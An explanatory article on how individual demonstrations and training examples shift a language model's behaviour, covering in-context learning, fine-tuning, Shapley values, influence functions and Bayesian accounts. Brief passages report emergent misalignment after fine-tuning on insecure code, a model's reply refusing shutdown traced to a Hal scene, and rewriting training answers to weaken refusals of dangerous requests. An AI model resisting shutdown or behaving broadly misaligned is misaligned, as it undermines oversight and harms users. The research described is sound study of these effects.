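# Which examples change a language model's behaviour most, and why

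## What is a demonstration, and in what ways can it change a model?

A language model is a program that continues text. People often steer one by showing it a few inputs together with the outputs they want, and the model continues the pattern. They can put these examples in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers, or train the model on them. Either way, some examples change its behaviour far more than others. Adding one more film review to a prompt may change nothing, but training a model on a set of badly written computer programs can change its answers to questions that have nothing to do with programming.

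An example here is an input paired with an output. It is called a demonstration when it appears in the prompt, and a training example when developers use it to change the model itself.

### The parts of a demonstration

The model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

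Classification needs no extra machinery. To find out whether a sentence is favourable, one writes a text that stops just where the verdict should come, and compares the probability of "positive" with that of "negative". Here is such a text with three demonstrations in front of the question:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
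Sentiment: negative

Review: The last scene is the best thing I saw all year.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The jokes fall flat and the story goes nowhere.
Sentiment:
```

In each demonstration, the review is the input and the word "positive" or "negative" is the label. Separators mark where one piece stops and the next begins. Here they are the words "Review:" and "Sentiment:", the line breaks and the blank lines. Each demonstration also has a position, and the third is closest to the question. The fourth review has no label because the model must supply it.

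The separators, which a human reader hardly notices, are tokens in the same string as the reviews, so they can shift the model's probabilities too. Anthropic's guide *Prompting best practices* advises users to wrap every example in a pair of tags so that the company's Claude models can tell examples from instructions.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey of how demonstrations affect models, write the whole prompt as $C = \{I, S, x_{test}\}$: an instruction $I$, a set $S$ of $K$ demonstrations, and the test input. The film prompt has $K = 3$ and no instruction. (The notation is slightly misleading, since a set has no order and a prompt always has one.) What the model computes is the probability of a label $y$ given everything before it:

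$$P(y \mid I, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x_{test})$$

A demonstration can act on the answer only by changing this probability.

### In-context learning

Prompts of this kind became common with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. Until then, developers who wanted a model to do a new task usually trained it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 without such training. They gave it an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction and one demonstration (one-shot), or as many demonstrations as would fit in its input (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's score rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Larger models also tended to gain more from demonstrations.

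Picking up a task from demonstrations in the prompt is called in-context learning. Training sets a model's weights, its adjustable values (GPT-3 has 175 billion). In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing the text. Once the demonstrations are removed, they have no effect on later answers. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks it had already learned in training, a question that theories of in-context learning address.

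GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of its four latest models, nearly 500 times as much. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, a 2025 paper on long prompts, describes work with hundreds or even thousands of demonstrations. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that on many tasks with a large number of possible labels, performance was still rising after thousands of demonstrations. Everyday prompts use fewer demonstrations. Anthropic recommends three to five, and with so few, the choice of each one can matter a good deal.

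### Fine-tuning

The other way is fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on a chosen set of examples. Understanding how a single example changes the weights requires two concepts, loss and gradient.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted the right answer. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ the model gave the correct token, $L = -\log p$. Suppose the fourth film review is now a training example with the label "negative". If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. At 0.9 it is about 0.11, and at 1 it is zero.

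The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. Training then moves every weight a small step the other way:

$$w_{new} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Repeating this many times over many examples brings the loss down.

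The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the correct token is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This is −0.75 when $p = 0.25$ and −0.1 when $p = 0.9$, so the derivative is 7.5 times as large for the badly predicted label. How far the example moves the model also depends on how this gradient passes back through the network to the weights, and the effect on other questions depends on which weights change. Training also averages the loss over a batch, so each example shares its steps with others.

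Developers fine-tune nearly every model the public uses. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. In the last stage, alignment, developers train the model to be helpful and avoid harm. The later stages change the model's weights, so the change remains after a conversation ends and applies to every future prompt, including prompts on subjects the training examples never covered.

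Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The comparison suggests that a model might learn different things from the same material by the two methods. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a large difference in a test using 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities. They worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of a certain film. The model then had to choose the right name from four options when given the description. It was right almost every time when all the sentences were in its prompt. After fine-tuning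 on the same sentences, it was almost never right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it kept choosing names that had come at the end of training sentences.

That result seems to clearly favour the prompt, but Ghosh and colleagues got a different one using strings of symbols generated from artificial grammars. They showed up to 1,024 strings to 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion weights, either in the prompt, separated by semicolons, or as training data. A model passed if it gave valid new strings a higher probability than invalid ones, including near misses. Fine-tuning generally did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, and the two performed equally on strings from a different language. In-context learning results also varied a great deal between models, while fine-tuning results did not.

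One study is about facts and the other about grammar, so they don't really contradict each other. Together they show that neither route is always better, at least for models of this size and age (neither comparison covers the strongest models of 2026). A finding about which examples matter most in a prompt may therefore not hold when the same examples go into training.

### Correct, influential and useful examples

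In practice, an example can be good, correct or helpful without being all three.

The correctness of an example depends only on whether its label fits its input. Its influence is how much the model's behaviour changes when someone adds, removes or reweights the example, which also depends on the model, the question and the other examples present. Its utility is how much that change improves performance on the questions one cares about, and it can be negative.

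Suppose the model, given the film prompt, assigns "negative" a probability of 0.80 for the fourth review, but only 0.65 when the second demonstration is removed. That demonstration then has an influence of 0.15 on this answer, by about the simplest of the several measures researchers use. The influence is useful here because "negative" is the right label. If the fourth review were instead favourable but written in sour language, the same push towards "negative" would do harm, even though the demonstration would still be correct.

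A demonstration can help a model even when its label is wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and tested models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all of the models, and in most it stayed clearly above the level with no demonstrations. A demonstration with a wrong label still shows what sort of text to expect, which labels exist and what form an answer takes. The tests covered only classification and multiple-choice tasks on models from 2022 or earlier, so the result may not hold for other tasks or newer models.

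A correct example can also lower a model's accuracy. In the GPT-3 paper's results on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the model scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model may need several demonstrations to recognise the fill-in-the-blank pattern. However, the zero-shot prompt had a different format, so the drop at one demonstration may be partly due to that difference.

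Newer and stronger evidence comes from *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models, models that write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The researchers took detailed solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and put the ones closest to each test question in the prompts of five open models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a single demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. This was partly because the models copied from the demonstrations. One test problem shared the phrase "digits 1–8" with its demonstration, and the model reused the demonstration's trick for splitting the digits into two groups, which did not fit the new problem. The solutions were useful when GPT-4.1 first extracted the general strategy from a demonstration and then solved the problem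 without the demonstration in view. Its score on the competition rose from 34% to 48%.

Utility is usually an average over many questions, so it can hide a demonstration's influence. If a demonstration corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten correct ones wrong, the total score stays the same even though twenty answers have changed.

### Terms from safety research

Safety research often studies whether a model answers a request or refuses it. The reason for refusing is typically that the answer could help someone do harm. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. For example, a model that refuses 97 out of 100 has a rate of 3%. A demonstration that raises this rate is useful to an attacker and harmful to the developer, so its utility depends on whose aims it is judged by.

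Alignment data is training examples or documents meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Much of it consists of comparisons between replies. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the model could either decline, saying that embezzlement is a felony, or begin to explain how to fake expense reports. The developers mark the first reply as accepted and the second as rejected, and train the model to produce replies like the first.

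Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model has seen or been trained on bad examples from one narrow subject. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly on matters unrelated to coding. The training set held 6,000 examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, so what the model learned from the examples depended on the purpose they seemed to serve.

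Later work has tightened the definition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a case only if fine-tuning caused the increase in bad content, and both the prompts and the bad content lie outside the subject of the training examples. A model trained on insecure code that includes such code in an answer about cookery would not qualify. The definition covers only fine-tuning, but prompting may have a similar effect. Afonin and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), report that narrow demonstrations can produce broad misalignment without any training.

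## How do researchers measure the influence of one example?

Comparing the film-review prompt with and without its second demonstration is an example of leave-one-out, the simplest measure of influence. Researchers usually compare accuracy over a set of test questions rather than the probability of one answer. This takes little compute for demonstrations, because each one needs only one extra pass through the questions. But an important demonstration can seem to have no influence when another one in the prompt has the same effect.

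### Demonstrations that duplicate each other

Suppose there are three demonstrations, A, B and C, and a model's accuracy with each combination is as follows.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| none | 50 |
| A | 60 |
| B | 60 |
| C | 55 |
| A and B | 62 |
| A and C | 70 |
| B and C | 70 |
| A, B and C | 72 |

Removing A lowers accuracy from 72 to 70, so A gets a leave-one-out score of 2 points, and so does B. Removing C lowers it to 62, so C gets 10. Someone shortening the prompt might delete both A and B because of their low scores, but accuracy would then drop to 55. Either A or B adds 10 points to an empty prompt, but adding the other brings only 2 more, because they largely duplicate each other. Their scores are low because removing one leaves its duplicate in place.

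The Shapley value, from game theory, gets around this by averaging a demonstration's contribution over every combination of the others. One way to compute it is to imagine adding the demonstrations to the prompt one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. The orders are used only for the calculation, which assumes that accuracy depends on which demonstrations are present and not on their order. A adds 10 points in each of the two orders where it comes first, 2 when it follows B alone, 15 when it follows C alone, and 2 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average is 41/6, or about 6.8. B gets the same value, and C gets 50/6, or about 8.3. The three values add up to 22 points, the full gain from 50 to 72, while the leave-one-out scores add up to only 14.

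For $n$ demonstrations, with $U(S)$ as the accuracy when the prompt contains the set $S$, *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) gives the general formula:

$$SV_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of sets of a given size, so the formula averages the gains within each size and then averages across sizes. A's average gain is 10 with no other demonstrations, 8.5 with one and 2 with two, and the average of these three numbers is again 6.8.

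Which number is more useful depends on the situation, and neither is the "true" influence. If the prompt already contains all three demonstrations and one has to be removed, leave-one-out correctly shows that it should be A or B. The Shapley value is more useful when the rest of the prompt is still undecided.

The Shapley value also takes much more computation, because it considers every combination of demonstrations. Three demonstrations make 8 combinations, but twenty make more than a million. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate it by sampling in *DemoShapley*. They draw a random sequence of demonstrations, add them to the prompt one by one, record the change in accuracy at each step, and repeat. In one test they chose 16 film-review demonstrations for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and had it classify sentences from financial news. Accuracy was 65.2% with the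 demonstrations of highest Shapley value, 59.4% with those of highest leave-one-out score and 53.2% with random ones. On a set of yes-or-no questions, however, accuracy was 56.8% with the Shapley choice and 56.2% with the random one.

### Averaging over many random prompts

A simpler approach is to make many random prompts from a pool of candidates and compare those that contain a given demonstration with those that don't. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, an early study of the method, call the result in-context influence:

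$$I(x) = \text{average accuracy of prompts with } x \; - \; \text{average accuracy of prompts without } x$$

For each task, the researchers took 400 candidate examples and filled each prompt with as many as the model's input could hold, up to 52. They drew enough prompts for each candidate to appear at least 30 times on average, and measured each prompt's accuracy on 200 validation questions. The nine tasks included yes-or-no reading questions, school science and word meanings. The models were open and had 6 to 30 billion weights.

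To test the scores, they built new prompts from the top fifth of the candidates and from the bottom fifth, and compared their accuracy on 500 fresh questions. The largest of the 36 gaps they report across four models was 16.3 percentage points, for LLaMA-13B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The median gap was about 2 points, and in six cases the prompts from the bottom fifth did better. The models also rarely agreed on which demonstrations were best, although models from the same family agreed more often. A demonstration that scores highly with one model may therefore not do so with another.

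A helpful demonstration can also get a negative score if the others in the pool help more. Suppose every prompt in the example with A, B and C holds exactly two demonstrations. Prompts with A average 66 and the one without it scores 70, so A has an in-context influence of −4, even though adding A never lowers accuracy in the table. When all prompts have the same length, leaving A out means including another demonstration in its place. Each score therefore compares a demonstration with its likely replacements, and the scores add up to zero if every combination counts equally.

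The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any system that people can run repeatedly. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) applies a version of it to a robot controller. The controller tried its tasks ten times with each of 60 random sets of five demonstrations, drawn from a pool of 20. A regression then estimated how much each demonstration added to the success rate.

### Separating number, choice and order

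Prompts with different numbers of demonstrations usually also differ in which demonstrations they contain and how they are ordered. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) designed a procedure to isolate the effect of the number. They drew 20 demonstrations at random, shuffled them, and measured accuracy after adding each one, starting from an empty prompt. They repeated this for 20 shuffles of the same demonstrations, to average out the order, and for five different draws, to average out the choice. They tested eight open models, with 160 million to 13 billion weights, on eight tasks.

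On average, most of the improvement came within the first eight demonstrations, in line with earlier advice. In individual runs, however, accuracy kept rising and falling up to 20 demonstrations, and the best result could come at almost any point. For nearly every model and task, whether one demonstration was better than none depended on which one it was. The average curve is therefore a poor guide to how a particular prompt will perform.

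Schoch and Ji also used their measurements to pick demonstrations, with poor results. With Llama 2 13B on a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the six demonstrations with the highest average accuracy gave steady results, but random ones did better whenever the prompt held more than one. Schoch and Ji do not settle on a cause. One possibility is that the best demonstrations duplicate each other. In the table above, A and B are the two best single demonstrations but make the worst pair.

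### Influence functions for training examples

Leave-one-out is much harder with training examples, because removing one means retraining the model without it. Testing every example in a set of 64,000 would take 64,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of each removal using a single trained model. The derivation below follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

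Write $w$ for the full list of weights, $L(z, w)$ for the loss on training example $z$, and $J(w)$ for the average loss over all $n$ examples. Suppose training has found the weights $w^*$ that make $J$ as small as possible. Now give $z$ a little extra weight, $\epsilon$, in the training objective. The best weights become

$$w(\epsilon) = \arg\min_w \left[ J(w) + \epsilon \, L(z, w) \right]$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ changes nothing, and setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ entirely.

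The next step is to see how this optimum moves. At a minimum the gradient (written $\nabla$) is zero, so

$$\nabla J(w(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \, \nabla L(z, w(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H \frac{dw}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, w^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dw}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, w^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of $J$. It describes the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights change.

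Finally, let $f(w)$ be the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

$$I_f(z) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(w^*)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, w^*)$$

If the score is positive, giving $z$ more weight should strengthen the behaviour. Multiplying it by $-1/n$ gives the predicted effect of removing $z$.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the loss on $z$ gives the example's push on each weight. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement of the weights. The movement is small where the average loss curves steeply, because moving far there would make the model worse on the other examples, and large where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of $f$ then gives the effect of that movement on the behaviour. An example scores zero if it moves only weights that don't affect the behaviour.

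Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, the training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from $w$. The best $w$ is the mean, 3, and the curvature is 1. The gradient for the number 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so $dw/d\epsilon = 3$. Removing that example means $\epsilon = -1/4$, and the formula predicts that $w$ will fall by 0.75, to 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The prediction is off because the formula assumes that $w$ changes in proportion to $\epsilon$, which is accurate only for small changes, and removing one of four examples is a large change. With thousands of examples, the relative error in this simple model would be negligible.

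### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 100 million weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries. No computer can practically store that table, let alone invert it. For neural networks, the inverse may not exist, since the loss can be flat in some directions. Researchers therefore substitute a related matrix that never gives negative curvature and add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal.

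The best-known way to make this matrix manageable is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer of the network separately, ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and the error signals passed back to its outputs. EK-FAC assumes these are statistically independent, which lets it replace the layer's large curvature matrix with two small ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. The independence assumption is not quite true, so EK-FAC then uses real gradients to correct the curvature along each of the directions derived from the small matrices.

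In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model previously analysed with influence functions had 300 million. EK-FAC was about as accurate as older methods and much faster. In one case, the researchers searched for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

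Gradient similarity is the cheap substitute. It leaves out the curvature altogether, by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix, and compares the gradient of the training example $z$ with the gradient of a test question $z'$:

$$\text{similarity} = \nabla L(z', w^*)^\top \, \nabla L(z, w^*)$$

The dot product of $\nabla L(z)$ and $\nabla L(z')$ estimates how training on $z$ affects the loss on $z'$. One small training step on $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, which changes the loss on $z'$ by about $-\eta$ times the dot product. If the dot product is positive, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$. Many researchers divide by the lengths of the two gradients so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

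Even this version needs a gradient for every training example. One gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, according to Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. They compress each gradient of a model with 32 billion weights from about 62 gigabytes to 116 kilobytes.

### Checking the scores by retraining

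The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and that the change in the example's weight is tiny. Real training usually violates the first two assumptions, and deleting thousands of examples violates the third. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that influence functions for neural networks estimate how the trained model responds to a small change in an example's weight, and do not directly predict what retraining without that example would produce. Grosse and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. A plausible list of top examples is therefore weak evidence, and a proper test requires changing the data, retraining the model and measuring how its behaviour changes.

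Heo and colleagues tested influence scores in two ways with GPT-2. They retrained it on many random subsets of the data and checked whether the scores predicted which subsets would give better results. They also removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model, and measured how much worse it became compared with removing random examples. EK-FAC did best among the methods that scale to billions of weights. Retraining models with 1 to 32 billion weights in this way would have taken too much computation, so for those they only checked whether their compressed scores agreed with EK-FAC's, which are also estimates.

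Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test with GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and another without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself". They kept only the test questions that the first model alone got right, so the missing sentences should be the cause of the difference. Depending on the method and the grammatical property, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property, but for reflexive pronouns the best figure was 30%. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, such as which city is the capital of France, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three approximations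 tested, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the correction, was the most reliable overall.

Results from fine-tuning are more discouraging. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026) tried to weaken broad behaviours by removing the training examples that several attribution methods rated most responsible for them. This often worked less well than removing examples at random.

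### Reweighting examples and rewriting their answers

That kind of failure may mean that the scores identify the wrong examples, or that they identify the right ones but removal is a poor way to use them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by keeping the selected examples fixed and varying what they did with them.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 examples. They studied one behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no answer. They used EK-FAC to predict which 1,600 examples (2.5%) would most strengthen this behaviour and which 1,600 would most weaken it, and labelled these groups "helpful" and "harmful". In one harmful example, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the training answer was a confident comparison. The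 researchers then deleted each group, doubled its weight in training, or kept its questions and replaced the answers with stock replies. These replies either declined to answer or eagerly agreed, as in "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." After each change, they retrained the model with the remaining data in the same order.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights did not help. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after the researchers replaced answers with refusals.

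| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The comparison with random examples matters most, because any set of 1,600 refusals might make a model more cautious. Rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in all four models, though only slightly larger for Gemma's harmful group. In OLMo2-1B, choosing examples to rewrite by EK-FAC score also worked better than choosing them by gradient similarity. However, OLMo2-7B also declined more questions that it could have answered, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

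Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested how well OLMo2-7B refuses dangerous requests. On one set of harmful prompts, the model's safety score was 0.79 with the original data. Rewriting the helpful examples as refusals raised it to 0.88, and rewriting them as agreement lowered it to 0.33. Deleting them or doubling their weight left it at about 0.78. But the refusals also lowered the model's score on harmless questions that merely look dangerous, from 0.52 to 0.25.

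These results suggest that influence scores are better at finding which training examples are relevant to a behaviour than at predicting the effect of removing them. The formula estimates only the effect of a small change in the weight of the original answer. It does not estimate the effect of replacing that answer with a different one, which turned out to matter far more. Deletion may have done so little partly because the model could learn the same thing from many of the 62,400 remaining examples, just as B substitutes for A in a prompt. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

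## Why does a model give some examples more weight than others?

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values can show that one demonstration matters more than another, but they don't explain why. Part of the answer may be that a few demonstrations usually fit more than one task. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, illustrate this with a prompt about countries and cities:

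```
Japan → Tokyo
France → Paris
USA →
```

A prompt might give the examples "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", then ask for the United States. The answer is Washington if the task is to name capitals, but New York if it is to name largest cities. The examples fit both tasks, because Tokyo and Paris are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" would show that the task is to name largest cities, because neither city is a capital.

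### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much each demonstration should count. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the task is to name the largest city, $B$ the hypothesis that it is to name the capital, and $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ the demonstrations. Then

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid d_1, \ldots, d_n)}{P(B \mid d_1, \ldots, d_n)} = \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(d_i \mid A)}{P(d_i \mid B)}$$

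The left side is the posterior log-odds of $A$ against $B$. With only two hypotheses, log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, log-odds of 3 mean about 95%, and −3 means about 5%. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which describe how probable $A$ was before any demonstrations. Each demonstration then adds its log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that demonstration is under the two hypotheses. (Adding the ratios up like this assumes that the demonstrations are independent of each other once the task is fixed.)

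A demonstration has a large effect if it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. If it is equally probable under both, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, the logarithm of that ratio is 0, and the demonstration changes nothing, however correct or typical it is.

In the city prompt, suppose that capitals start out nine times as probable as largest cities, so the prior log-odds of $A$ are −2.2 and its probability is 10%. Tokyo and Paris add nothing, and a hundred more demonstrations like them would still leave the probability at 10%. Now suppose that "Australia → Sydney" has a probability of 0.9 under $A$ and 0.01 under $B$, where it could only be a mistake. It adds $\log 90 = 4.5$, which brings the log-odds to 2.3 and the probability of $A$ to 91%.

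Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do something like this calculation, although nobody trains them to. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the theories, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation. Their argument starts from pretraining. Most documents follow a consistent pattern, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that has to predict the next token will do better if it can infer the concept from the text so far. The same ability then works on a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

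$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}) \; d(\text{concept})$$

As demonstrations accumulate, the weight should concentrate on the concept they share.

One difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. In a real biography, the name of an unrelated person rarely comes straight after a nationality, so each jump from one demonstration to the next adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough demonstrations, the prediction still becomes the best possible one for the true concept $\theta^*$ if the following holds for every rival concept $\theta$:

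$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{start} + \epsilon_{delim}$$

$KL_j$ is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true concept at the $j$-th token of a demonstration, and $k$ is the number of tokens in the demonstration. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural jumps. If the inequality holds, each new demonstration shrinks the rival concept's weight by some factor on average, and the weight goes to zero. Longer demonstrations help because they have more tokens that can separate the concepts, while the number of jumps stays the same.

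The sum covers the input tokens as well as the label, so the inputs are also evidence about the task. A list of film reviews suggests a few likely tasks before any label appears. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab says that every component of a prompt, including its formatting, provides such evidence. This is one explanation of why demonstrations with random labels still helped in the experiments by Min and colleagues.

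Xie and colleagues tested the theory on very small models, with 28 to 115 million weights, trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text came from only one concept or when the prompts used concepts missing from the training text. The theory predicts the second failure, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with no prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises tasks from its training. Under this theory, a model only recognises them. This is hard to check in models trained on most of the public web, because almost any task resembles something in the training data.

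### How evidence builds up

If all demonstrations are equally informative, Bayes' rule says that the log-odds grow in proportion to their number. Real models respond more slowly than that. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a paper first posted in 2025, therefore add a discount:

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid N \text{ demonstrations})}{P(B \mid N \text{ demonstrations})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

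Here $b$ is the prior log-odds, $\gamma$ sets the amount of evidence per demonstration, and $\alpha$ sets the discount. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary Bayesian sum. The researchers added the exponent, which does not come from Bayes' rule, because earlier work had found that a model's predictions improve as a power of the prompt's length.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a company wants a model to write dates in the unusual order of year, day, month. Without demonstrations the model almost never does this, so let $b = -6$. If the evidence per demonstration is $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the log-odds are $-6 + \sqrt{N}$.

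| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of the unusual order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 81 | 3 | 95% |

The first nine demonstrations seem to do almost nothing, and then the behaviour changes quickly. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the halfway point:

$$N^* = \left( \frac{-b}{\gamma} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example, the number of demonstrations needed is $6^2 = 36$. If each demonstration were twice as informative, with $\gamma = 2$, the number would be $3^2 = 9$. Because of the discount, doubling the evidence per demonstration cuts the number needed to a quarter. Without the discount, it would only halve the number, from 6 to 3.

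Because of this curve, the measured influence of a demonstration can be misleading. In the example, the first demonstration adds a full unit of log-odds but raises the probability by only 0.4 percentage points, from 0.25% to 0.67%. The 36th adds less than a tenth as much evidence but raises the probability by 2 points. By the hundredth, the gain is below 0.1 points. Someone who removes a demonstration to measure its effect could therefore find no effect in a short prompt, a clear effect in a medium one and none in a long one, even though the demonstration contains the same information each time.

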